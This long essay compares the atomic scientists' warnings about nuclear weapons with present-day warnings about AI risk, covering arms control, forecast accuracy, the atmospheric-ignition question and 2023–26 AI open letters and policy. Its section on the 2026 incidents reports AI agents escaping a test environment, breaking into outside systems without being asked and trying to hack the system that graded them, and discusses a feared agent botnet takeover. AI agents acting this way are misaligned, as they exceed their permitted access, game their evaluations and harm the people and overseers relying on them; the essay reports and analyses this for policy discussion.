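Arms control began to reduce the number of weapons only in the late 1980s. By Mian's figures, the world had about 40,000 nuclear weapons in the late 1960s and 70,300 in 1986, fourteen years after SALT I. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and in 1991 the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, cut their long-range forces.

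These treaties required closer inspection than the 1972 agreements did. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though only one was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted.

The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and left in June 2002. President George W. Bush wanted a missile defence against countries such as North Korea, and the treaty did not allow one. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Countries began signing a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but the US Senate voted against it in 1999 and it has never entered into force.

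New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let inspectors check them. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021. Critics quoted in CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* thought President Biden should have asked for something in return. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026.

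Governments can keep to such limits without a treaty, as they did with nuclear tests after 1958. But that moratorium lasted less than three years, and a test is much easier to detect than an extra warhead. Without inspectors, each side can count the other's silos and submarines from space, but it has to estimate how many warheads the missiles carry.

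## Which warnings came true and what they achieved

A warning's accuracy did not determine its effect. Franck and colleagues predicted almost exactly how long the American nuclear monopoly would last, but had no visible effect on the decision to bomb Japan. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum helped start the Manhattan Project, even though its estimate of the critical mass was wrong by a factor of more than 70.

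### Why a heeded warning can look false

Most warnings are conditional. At a news conference in March 1963, Kennedy was worried about the slow talks on a test ban. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes him as "haunted by the feeling" that by 1970, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four. A summary of the news conference on the website Realtime1960s adds that he predicted 15 or 20 by 1975, and he also said there could be as many as 25 at some point in the 1970s. Only five countries had tested a bomb by 1970. Israel had probably built one without testing it, and India tested one in 1974.

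Kennedy may have exaggerated the danger, or governments may have acted to reduce it. After 1963 they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Sweden gave up its bomb programme, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon theirs. The final number of nuclear powers would be low either way, so it can't show which explanation is right. It is more useful to ask why countries that could have built a bomb didn't. South Korea stopped largely because its main ally threatened to withdraw support, so at least part of the gap between the forecast and the outcome came from efforts to prevent what Kennedy feared.

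Kennedy hoped a test ban would stop the spread of the bomb, but the ban he got allowed underground tests, and India used one to join the nuclear powers. He seems to have been right that somebody had to resist the spread, but to have overestimated how much depended on a test ban.

People can also credit a warning with preventing something that was not going to happen. Frisch and Peierls warned of a German bomb, the Allies built their own, and Germany never got one. But Germany failed mostly for internal reasons, and an Allied bomb could at best have deterred Hitler from using a German one.

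### Forecasts and outcomes

The British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow made the boldest forecast in a speech to a meeting of American scientists in December 1960, published as *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said that a dozen or more states could acquire fission and fusion bombs in perhaps six years. If enough states made enough bombs, he said, it was certain that some would blow up within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness.

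| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MAUD committee, 1941 | A bomb with 10 kg of uranium-235 would yield 3.6 kilotons | The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kilotons from 64 kg of enriched uranium |
| MAUD committee, 1941 | A plant for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million | The American plants cost at least $870 million |
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | The Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years | Just under five years (August 1949) |
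| Groves, 1945 | The Soviet Union would need twenty years | Four years |
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | Rivals might need three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the American head start | Four years |
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | Rivals might draw even in eight or ten years | About 25 years, counting land-based long-range missiles |
| Los Alamos scientists, 1954 | The Castle Bravo test would yield 5 megatons | 15 megatons |
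| American intelligence, late 1950s | The Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s | Probably about four launchers in 1961 |
| Snow, 1960 | Some bombs would go off within ten years | None has, except in tests |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Ten nuclear powers by 1970, and 15 to 25 during the 1970s | Five or six by 1970, and nine today |

The MAUD committee estimated the bomb's yield much more accurately than its cost. Ord considers the yield estimate good enough for practical planning, and very close when measured per kilogram. But the committee expected each bomb to cost $1.4 million to produce once the plant was running, and Ord calculates that the real figure was about $97 million. The gap was partly due to the Americans putting five or six times as much uranium-235 into each bomb as the committee had assumed. Even so, a government that had seen the true costs in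 1941 might well have decided to wait until after the war.

Franck and his colleagues predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb more accurately than Groves because they based their forecast on what Soviet physicists already knew, while he based his on the poor state of Soviet industry. They were also somewhat lucky, because Soviet spies they did not know about sped up the project. Without the spies, their forecast would probably have been a year or two too short, though still far more accurate than his.

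Snow presented his claim as a statistical truth, but for a 95 per cent chance of at least one explosion in ten years, the chance in each year would have to be about 26 per cent, and he had no evidence for a rate that high. He was right that accidents would happen. Less than a month after his speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and the ordinary explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, partly because designers had worked hard to keep an accidental detonation of the explosives from starting one.

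### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

One early warning concerned only physics, so a calculation could settle it. In the summer of 1942, a small group under Oppenheimer was discussing the hydrogen bomb at Berkeley when Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. Heat from that fusion might then fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to take a train to Michigan to discuss it with Compton.

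Meanwhile Bethe worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced Teller. At Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski study it more thoroughly. In 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report.

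*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains how Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A patch of very hot air gains energy from fusion and loses energy as X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The burning can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. They divided the loss by the gain and called the result the safety factor. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that every fusion would release as much energy as the most energetic reaction they considered.

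Even then the air always lost more energy than it gained, but the safety factor fell as the temperature rose. At worst it was about 1.6, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* This is a ratio, not a probability. At the most dangerous temperature, the air would lose about 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gained, and would therefore cool down.

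The most dangerous temperature was also over 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated the temperature of the air or water around an actual bomb at roughly one million degrees, because the bomb's heavy casing and other inert parts absorb much of the heat. As a check, he noted that the elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, where they take millions or billions of years to burn at central temperatures of about 20 million degrees. He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but wanted physicists to repeat the analysis before testing any improved bomb.

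Ord is less comfortable with how the scientists reached their answer. Secrecy kept outsiders from checking it, and the people doing the calculation wanted the bomb to work. He also points to Castle Bravo, where the same laboratory misjudged a fusion reaction it had studied for much longer. The comparison is fair because the scientists there had overlooked a source of energy, and a safety factor can't account for a reaction nobody has thought of. But to ignite the atmosphere, an overlooked reaction in air would have had to be enormously more powerful than any the physicists knew, and nothing observed in stars suggested one. The decision to go ahead with the test in July 1945 was probably sound, although a few outside physicists should have reviewed it.

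Experiments later confirmed the result that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion, without telling the experimenters why, and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than 2,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

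In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article after interviewing Compton. It led to a popular story that he let the test proceed because the chance of destroying the world was three in a million. In the passage quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that figure is the highest risk Compton would have accepted, not a risk that anyone had calculated. Horgan repeats another version, in which Compton calculated the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth as high. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all.

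The physicists' method also could not have produced such a figure, because it compares two rates of energy flow and doesn't give odds. If Compton did name three in a million as his limit, it was not very cautious. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant an expected loss of some 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later.

### Why there has been no nuclear war

Bethe thought war was an "immeasurably greater danger" to people than a burning atmosphere. No calculation could test that warning, because it depended on what governments would do. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and there are at least four explanations for this.

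Deterrence explains much of why there was no third world war. The United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Berlin and Cuba, and both times they stepped back. The political scientist John Mueller argues that after two world wars the great powers would have avoided another one anyway. He may be partly right, but the bomb gave them a much stronger reason to avoid it.

Deterrence doesn't explain why the United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where its opponents had none. Israel's nuclear weapons didn't stop Egypt and Syria from attacking in 1973, and Britain's didn't stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982. The attackers apparently did not expect a nuclear response.

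The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes such cases to a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong and not just unwise. Some of the best evidence for the taboo is the record of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, at which Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that it would have to be destroyed. Their wish to destroy it suggests that it was restraining them.

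The public's attachment to the taboo looks weaker. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that a majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may hold back simply because they don't want to encourage others to use the bomb. The taboo has probably made a difference in wars that the nuclear power could afford to lose, but nobody knows whether it would restrain a government that was about to fall.

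Arms control can't explain why there was no nuclear war in the early years, because hardly any agreements existed before 1963. It has probably done more to prevent one since then, by giving governments ways to communicate in a crisis and by making it harder for one person to set off a weapon.

The remaining explanation is luck, and two incidents show why people take it seriously. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. According to Orlov, a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm Savitsky.

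Historians are unsure how close the submarine came to firing. Other Soviet submariners disputed Orlov's story. In a 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead firing their guns and Savitsky briefly took it for an attack. In both versions, a colleague steadied a frightened captain who had a nuclear weapon, but they differ on what the captain ordered and why.

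On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the reports. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though he is often called the man who saved the world. Even if he had reported an attack, specialists on Soviet forces think his superiors would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm it, and the radars would have shown nothing.

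These near-accidents can therefore support pessimism, because of how often something went wrong, or optimism, because of how often someone or something caught the error. Optimists have to assume that the safeguards would not all fail together. That assumption is least safe in a crisis, when everyone is tired and expecting an attack.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't settle the matter either. If the risk had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding war for 81 years would have been less than 2 per cent (0.95⁸¹ ≈ 0.016), so a constant risk that high is unlikely. But at 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 44 per cent, which fits the record quite well, and a risk of that size would make war more likely than not over the next century. Deterrence has probably prevented deliberate attacks between the large powers, but the record is too short to show that accidents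 are under control. The risk may also be growing, since Glaser notes that the global number of nuclear weapons is rising for the first time since the Cold War ended.

### What the warnings changed

One way to judge whether a warning had an effect is to ask whether decision-makers knew about it and acted differently because of it. The British warnings of 1940 and 1941 clearly meet both conditions. After American officials took in the MAUD results, spending on their programme grew from $15 million in its first three years to $1.8 billion in the next three. Einstein's letter reached the president, but little seems to have happened because of it.

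The 1945 warnings about using the bomb did not influence the decision to use it, since Szilard's petition never reached Truman and the Franck Report came too late to sway the Interim Committee. Ord thinks the petition's main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and fire many of its signatories.

Better access might not have helped. Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Franck and colleagues had an answer. They pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas, and that polls showed Americans disapproved of using it even to shorten the war with Japan, so Americans might also accept leaving the bomb unused. But this answer relied on public opinion, and the public did not know the bomb existed.

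Once they could speak openly after the war, the scientists helped defeat the May–Johnson bill and put atomic energy under civilian control. The evidence for this is strong, because the bill had the administration's backing and looked likely to pass before they organised. They also got international control onto the American government's agenda, but no treaty resulted. Kennedy's warning about the spread of the bomb probably helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but American officials had wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers for years, so it is unclear how much he added. Snow's warning does not seem to have led to any government decision.

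Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had great foresight and some notable successes, but did not obviously do good overall. This conclusion seems right for the wartime warnings, whose largest effect was to speed up the bomb's development, but it is too harsh if the later campaign against nuclear tests also counts.

That campaign has the best claim to have changed policy for the better. Pauling and others had warned the public about fallout for years before the 1963 treaty, and Kennedy defended the treaty in their terms. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that the treaty would benefit everyone on earth, including "our children and children's children", and that more than 90 governments had already signed. The Cuban crisis also pushed both sides towards an agreement, but much of the treaty's appeal was that it would stop the fallout, which people cared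 about because scientists had warned them.

The benefit is also measurable. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which Sakharov had warned about. Wiescher and Langanke report that its concentration in the atmosphere doubled in the 1960s and then fell rapidly as plants and other living things absorbed it. France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. No country has tested in the open air since.

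## AI risk warnings compared with the atomic scientists' warnings

People who want governments to act on warnings about AI often appeal to the atomic scientists' record. In Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat*, Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at a university in Denver, says that today's AI researchers sound a lot like the scientists in New Mexico in the days before Hiroshima. He thinks they deserve some credence because they see the advances sooner than everyone else. The argument runs as follows:

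1. Experts warned of nuclear weapons before the public could see the danger.
2. They were right about much of it.
3. AI experts now warn from a similar position.
4. Their warnings therefore deserve similar weight.

### What the atomic scientists could foresee

The first premise holds if secret warnings count. Before Hiroshima, the physicists wrote to officials, and in the early years they mostly urged them to build a bomb. The public could read about atomic weapons in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel, but AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) doubts that he wrote it to prevent anything. The scientists' well-known campaign began after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

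Jay's version also gets the laboratory wrong, since most of the objections in 1945 came from Chicago. The people closest to a technology are well placed to judge what it can do, but they are not obviously better than others at predicting how governments will use it. Like the scientists at Los Alamos, they may be too busy to consider that question.

The second premise is true mainly of the physics. The bomb worked, and the Soviet Union had one about as soon as Franck and his colleagues expected. The forecasts of catastrophe remain unresolved. Days after Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, the editor of the American magazine The Nation, wrote that without a powerful world authority over the bomb, humanity would sooner or later come to an end. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* finds her argument hardly weaker after eighty years and says that if she was right, there probably won't be anyone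 left to say so. That may be true, but her forecast should not count as a success yet, because only extinction could confirm it.

AI warnings also combine a claim that AI will soon be extremely capable with a claim that people may lose control of it or use it to do terrible harm. The nuclear case is good evidence that specialists can foresee a new capability years ahead, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can foresee a disaster.

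### The warnings since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked companies to stop training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, but they carried on. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes the statement, which gives no date and proposes no specific action, so it was hardly an early warning like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

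The warnings of 2026 are more specific. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", where "the frontier" means the most capable models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones.

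Szilard's petition had 136 signatures at Chicago and Oak Ridge, and Groves got rid of many of the people who signed it. In 2026, by contrast, employers supported the open letter from AI lab employees. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories therefore ran a much smaller risk than Szilard's, although nearly a quarter of them still withheld their names. The employers' help also makes it harder to tell from the letter what the employees would have asked for on their own.

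On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked outside computers without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

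Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. This is a full early warning because it includes a danger, a date and a request. But its accuracy will be hard to judge if the companies do slow down, because no one will be able to tell whether the botnet he said "could" happen would otherwise have appeared.

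He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. That view is convenient for him, since he was building such models, but it isn't foolish. In 1934 Szilard did not yet know which element could sustain a chain reaction, so precautions based on his first ideas might have applied to the wrong element. But waiting until the dangerous systems exist leaves less time to act.

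Other insiders are gloomier. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a narrower claim from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He believes no company has solved alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

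### How governments have responded

Bohr had to make his case to Churchill and Roosevelt in private, whereas Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. But easier access has not made heads of government more willing to agree. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The Soviet Union made a similar charge against the Baruch Plan.

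Alberto compares the dispute to Oppenheimer against Truman. The comparison is too favorable to the present American government, since Truman's proposed international control within a year of Hiroshima. The present government has taken some action, however. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) mentions a hotline with China for reporting incidents and a voluntary White House accord that supports measures similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

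Congress has moved slowly. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus there. The November elections then gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than the risk of extinction from AI.

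In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling that found four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if they slow development. But he points out that the president can veto any bill, and that an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Reaching those totals would require every Democrat plus about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

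| | Atomic scientists, 1939–46 | AI researchers and executives, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Physicists and chemists from the bomb projects, most with no say in policy | Employees and heads of the leading companies, academics, and people who have resigned |
| On what evidence | Measurements, calculations, and political judgement about rivals | The behaviour of current models, the pace of progress, and judgement about future models |
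| To whom | Officials in secret, then the public after Hiroshima | The public, legislators and governments together |
| What they ask | First a bomb, later restraint and international control | The means to slow down, outside evaluators and common limits; some want a ban |
| How governments respond | They build the bomb, reject advice on its use, and fail to agree on control | The United States has a voluntary accord and a hotline with China, but Congress is still debating bills |

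### Where the two cases differ

States owned the bomb, while private companies lead in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe list this difference first among the reasons nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. It means that a warning about AI has to persuade more people. In 1945 a scientist who convinced the president had convinced the only person who could use the weapon, whereas convincing the head of one AI company slows down only that company.

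Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises the nuclear comparison but finds it helpful for thinking about who makes the decisions. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that other people may use to cause great harm. She thinks both arrangements give one person too much responsibility. However, a launch kills people directly within the hour, while a released model does its damage later, through whoever misuses it. Gibbons quotes two other writers who say that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing such a capability to the public.

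The physicists could also calculate more than AI researchers can. Experimenters could measure the quantities that decide whether a chain reaction grows, and Frisch and Peierls proposed a way to determine the one they were unsure of. Nobody has comparable measurements for losing control of an AI system. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Nautilus. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance of everyone dying from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, at about 50 per cent. Neither estimate is a calculation that another researcher could check.

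Irving adds that he does not expect the evidence to push his estimate below 10 per cent or above 90 before people know the outcome. If he is right, AI researchers may never reach the stage that nuclear physicists reached in 1941, when the MAUD committee could tell the government that a bomb was feasible.

The atomic scientists could calculate only part of what they warned about, so their warnings differ less from today's AI warnings than they seem to. Franck could not calculate that the Soviet Union would race to build a bomb, and Szilard had no numbers for his chain reaction in 1934. Today's warnings about loss of control of AI resemble Szilard's in 1934, when doubt was reasonable, more than they resemble the Frisch-Peierls memorandum of 1940.

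AI experts also disagree more than the atomic scientists did. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises expert views collected by the magazine Wired. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss human extinction without quantified evidence, and she worries more about unreliable AI in nuclear operations. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expects AI to give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants the most advanced work to slow down. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

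By August 1945 no physicist doubted that the bomb worked, so they argued only about what to do. In early 1939 they still disagreed about whether the danger was real, and Fermi, who dismissed Szilard's worries, turned out to be wrong. Fermi's mistake shows that a respected sceptic can be wrong, but not that today's sceptics are. Several of them also worry about AI. Khlaaf and Kapoor both expect it to cause serious harm, but would focus attention on different dangers.

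### Whether the incidents of 2026 are visible evidence

The bombing of Hiroshima let people judge the danger of nuclear weapons for themselves. AI has had no equivalent, only a series of smaller shocks. The best known began in July 2026, when an internal test prompted OpenAI's agents to look for advanced ways of breaking into computers. They got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei writes that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed break-ins by three of its own models the same month.

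These incidents show that AI agents can attack outsiders without anyone asking them to, which sceptics could once dismiss as science fiction. People may still have been able to stop the attacks. The OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test, so they already had a reason to break into things, and by Amodei's own account nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Alberto leaves open whether the hacks of recent months came from an uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence. The difference matters because better security would fix negligence.

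The discovery in March 1939 that fission releases neutrons is a fair comparison. It showed that one necessary step in a chain reaction was real, but a bomb was still years away and uncertain. Unlike AI researchers, physicists soon knew roughly which steps remained. Amodei's forecast assumes that the agents' abilities will grow while their faults stay the same. That could happen, but safety researchers are trying to prevent it, and nobody can yet say how fast the abilities or the faults will change.

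The incidents have already had some political effect. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called them a "warning shot". Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two congressmen introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order that the most powerful AI systems be slowed or stopped. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill might not have applied to that breach. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

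Jay told Denver7 that the world probably needs a much bigger "flashpoint" before it takes AI seriously. The history of nuclear weapons gives little reason to count on one. Hiroshima led to talks but not to international control, and it sped up Stalin's programme. A spectacular AI disaster might frighten governments into cooperating, or it might show them how powerful the technology is and make them want it sooner.

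### When the people who warn also build

Szilard helped start the American bomb project and later petitioned against how the government meant to use the bomb. Amodei warns about AI and runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. His justification resembles the one for the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, that somebody worse might build the technology first. He writes that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. He also thinks that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

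The promise is important because the Manhattan Project had nothing like it. The scientists began out of fear of Germany, and almost all of them kept working after that fear had gone. A promise to stop is useful only if somebody knows what evidence would trigger it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Outside evaluators could help him find out, but thezvi also reports that the companies have withheld some of the access they promised evaluators, partly to protect trade secrets.

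The builders' financial interest makes their position harder to trust. British physicists suspected that Szilard wanted to profit from his patent, and the sums at stake now are far larger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that applied to everyone would also protect whoever was ahead. This is a good reason not to let the leading company write the rules, which is Karpf's main point, but a weaker reason to think the danger is imaginary.

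Coxon, Irving and Bengio have less to gain than the executives but are at least as worried, so marketing can't explain all of the alarm. Coxon had left Anthropic, and Bengio works at a university. Irving's estimate is higher than Hubinger's minimum. Their views are not fully independent, though, since people in a small field read the same papers and often used to work together.

### The selection problem

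People who argue from precedent cite nuclear weapons because that warning came true. Suppose experts have issued 100 independent warnings about new kinds of catastrophe, and each had a 5 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least one came true is 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If each had a 50 per cent chance, it is practically 100 per cent. Someone looking for a successful warning would almost certainly find one in either case, so finding one is almost no evidence of how reliable expert warnings are.

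A fair sample would list warnings by qualified people before anyone knew how they turned out, then record which harms occurred and which ones people prevented. No such list seems to exist. AI Impacts came closest when it looked for early action on unfamiliar risks that few leading scientists worried about, with little feedback along the way. All four examples in its collection concern nuclear weapons, and three are Szilard's. The collection was meant to show how often such efforts succeed, but the examples are too few and too closely related to do that.

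A larger sample of warnings would include both failures and successes. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Other cases would be hard to classify. Biologists paused some experiments on combining genes from different organisms in 1974 because they feared creating new diseases. No such outbreak followed, but it is still difficult to say how much the precautions contributed.

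The nuclear experts' forecasts were similarly mixed, with Franck's among the most accurate and Snow's among the least. So the proportion of expert warnings that come true is probably well above zero and well below one, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate. Even a low figure would not justify ignoring a warning of extinction, but it would mean that the case for acting has to rest on evidence about AI, with the atomic scientists as an illustration.

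AI is also less like the case AI Impacts had in mind in 2016. Some leading scientists now worry about the risk, and researchers can learn from testing models and from incidents like the one in July. Both changes make the present warnings easier to check than Szilard's were in 1934.

### What the comparison can still do

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She accepts most of the differences that critics list, including software that is hard to inspect, private developers, fast progress and disagreement about the risks. But she argues that some uses of the comparison don't require the two cases to be very similar.

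Concepts from nuclear history help people say exactly how AI is different. For example, most scholars who compared the nuclear and AI rivalries concluded that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general technology rather than a weapon. One study in the review combined the logic of arms races with that of patent races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages a developer to release an immature system sooner.

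The history also contains mistakes that can be instructive even if the technology is different. According to research cited by Hatz, the Baruch Plan failed because it seemed intended to preserve the American lead, and AI proposals should avoid the same fault. The Global Times's reaction to Amodei suggests that the advice is sound. Finally, the plans of the 1940s make radical ideas easier to discuss today, because serious officials once proposed that nations hand over their most dangerous technology.

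These benefits are real, but none of them makes an AI warning more likely to be true. The review also has a selection problem, because Hatz included only studies that used the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, and most of the researchers had presumably already found the comparison helpful. Zaidi and Dafoe sensibly rely less on how the nuclear case ended than on how people formed beliefs and made decisions along the way, since it happened only once and could easily have gone differently.

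The comparison with nuclear weapons can also lead people to consider competing to build advanced AI first. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the current competition "Manhattan Project 2".

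## Nuclear remedies proposed for AI

Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" is modeled on the race to build the bomb. Others have adapted the four responses to the bomb, beginning with deterrence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. They expect a state's rivals to sabotage its AI project before it gains sole control of superintelligence, because that control could let it dominate all the others. The rivals could begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance.

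Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while AI projects stay easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to avoid hardening these projects against attack, and to put data centres in remote places where bombing would kill few people. The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles.

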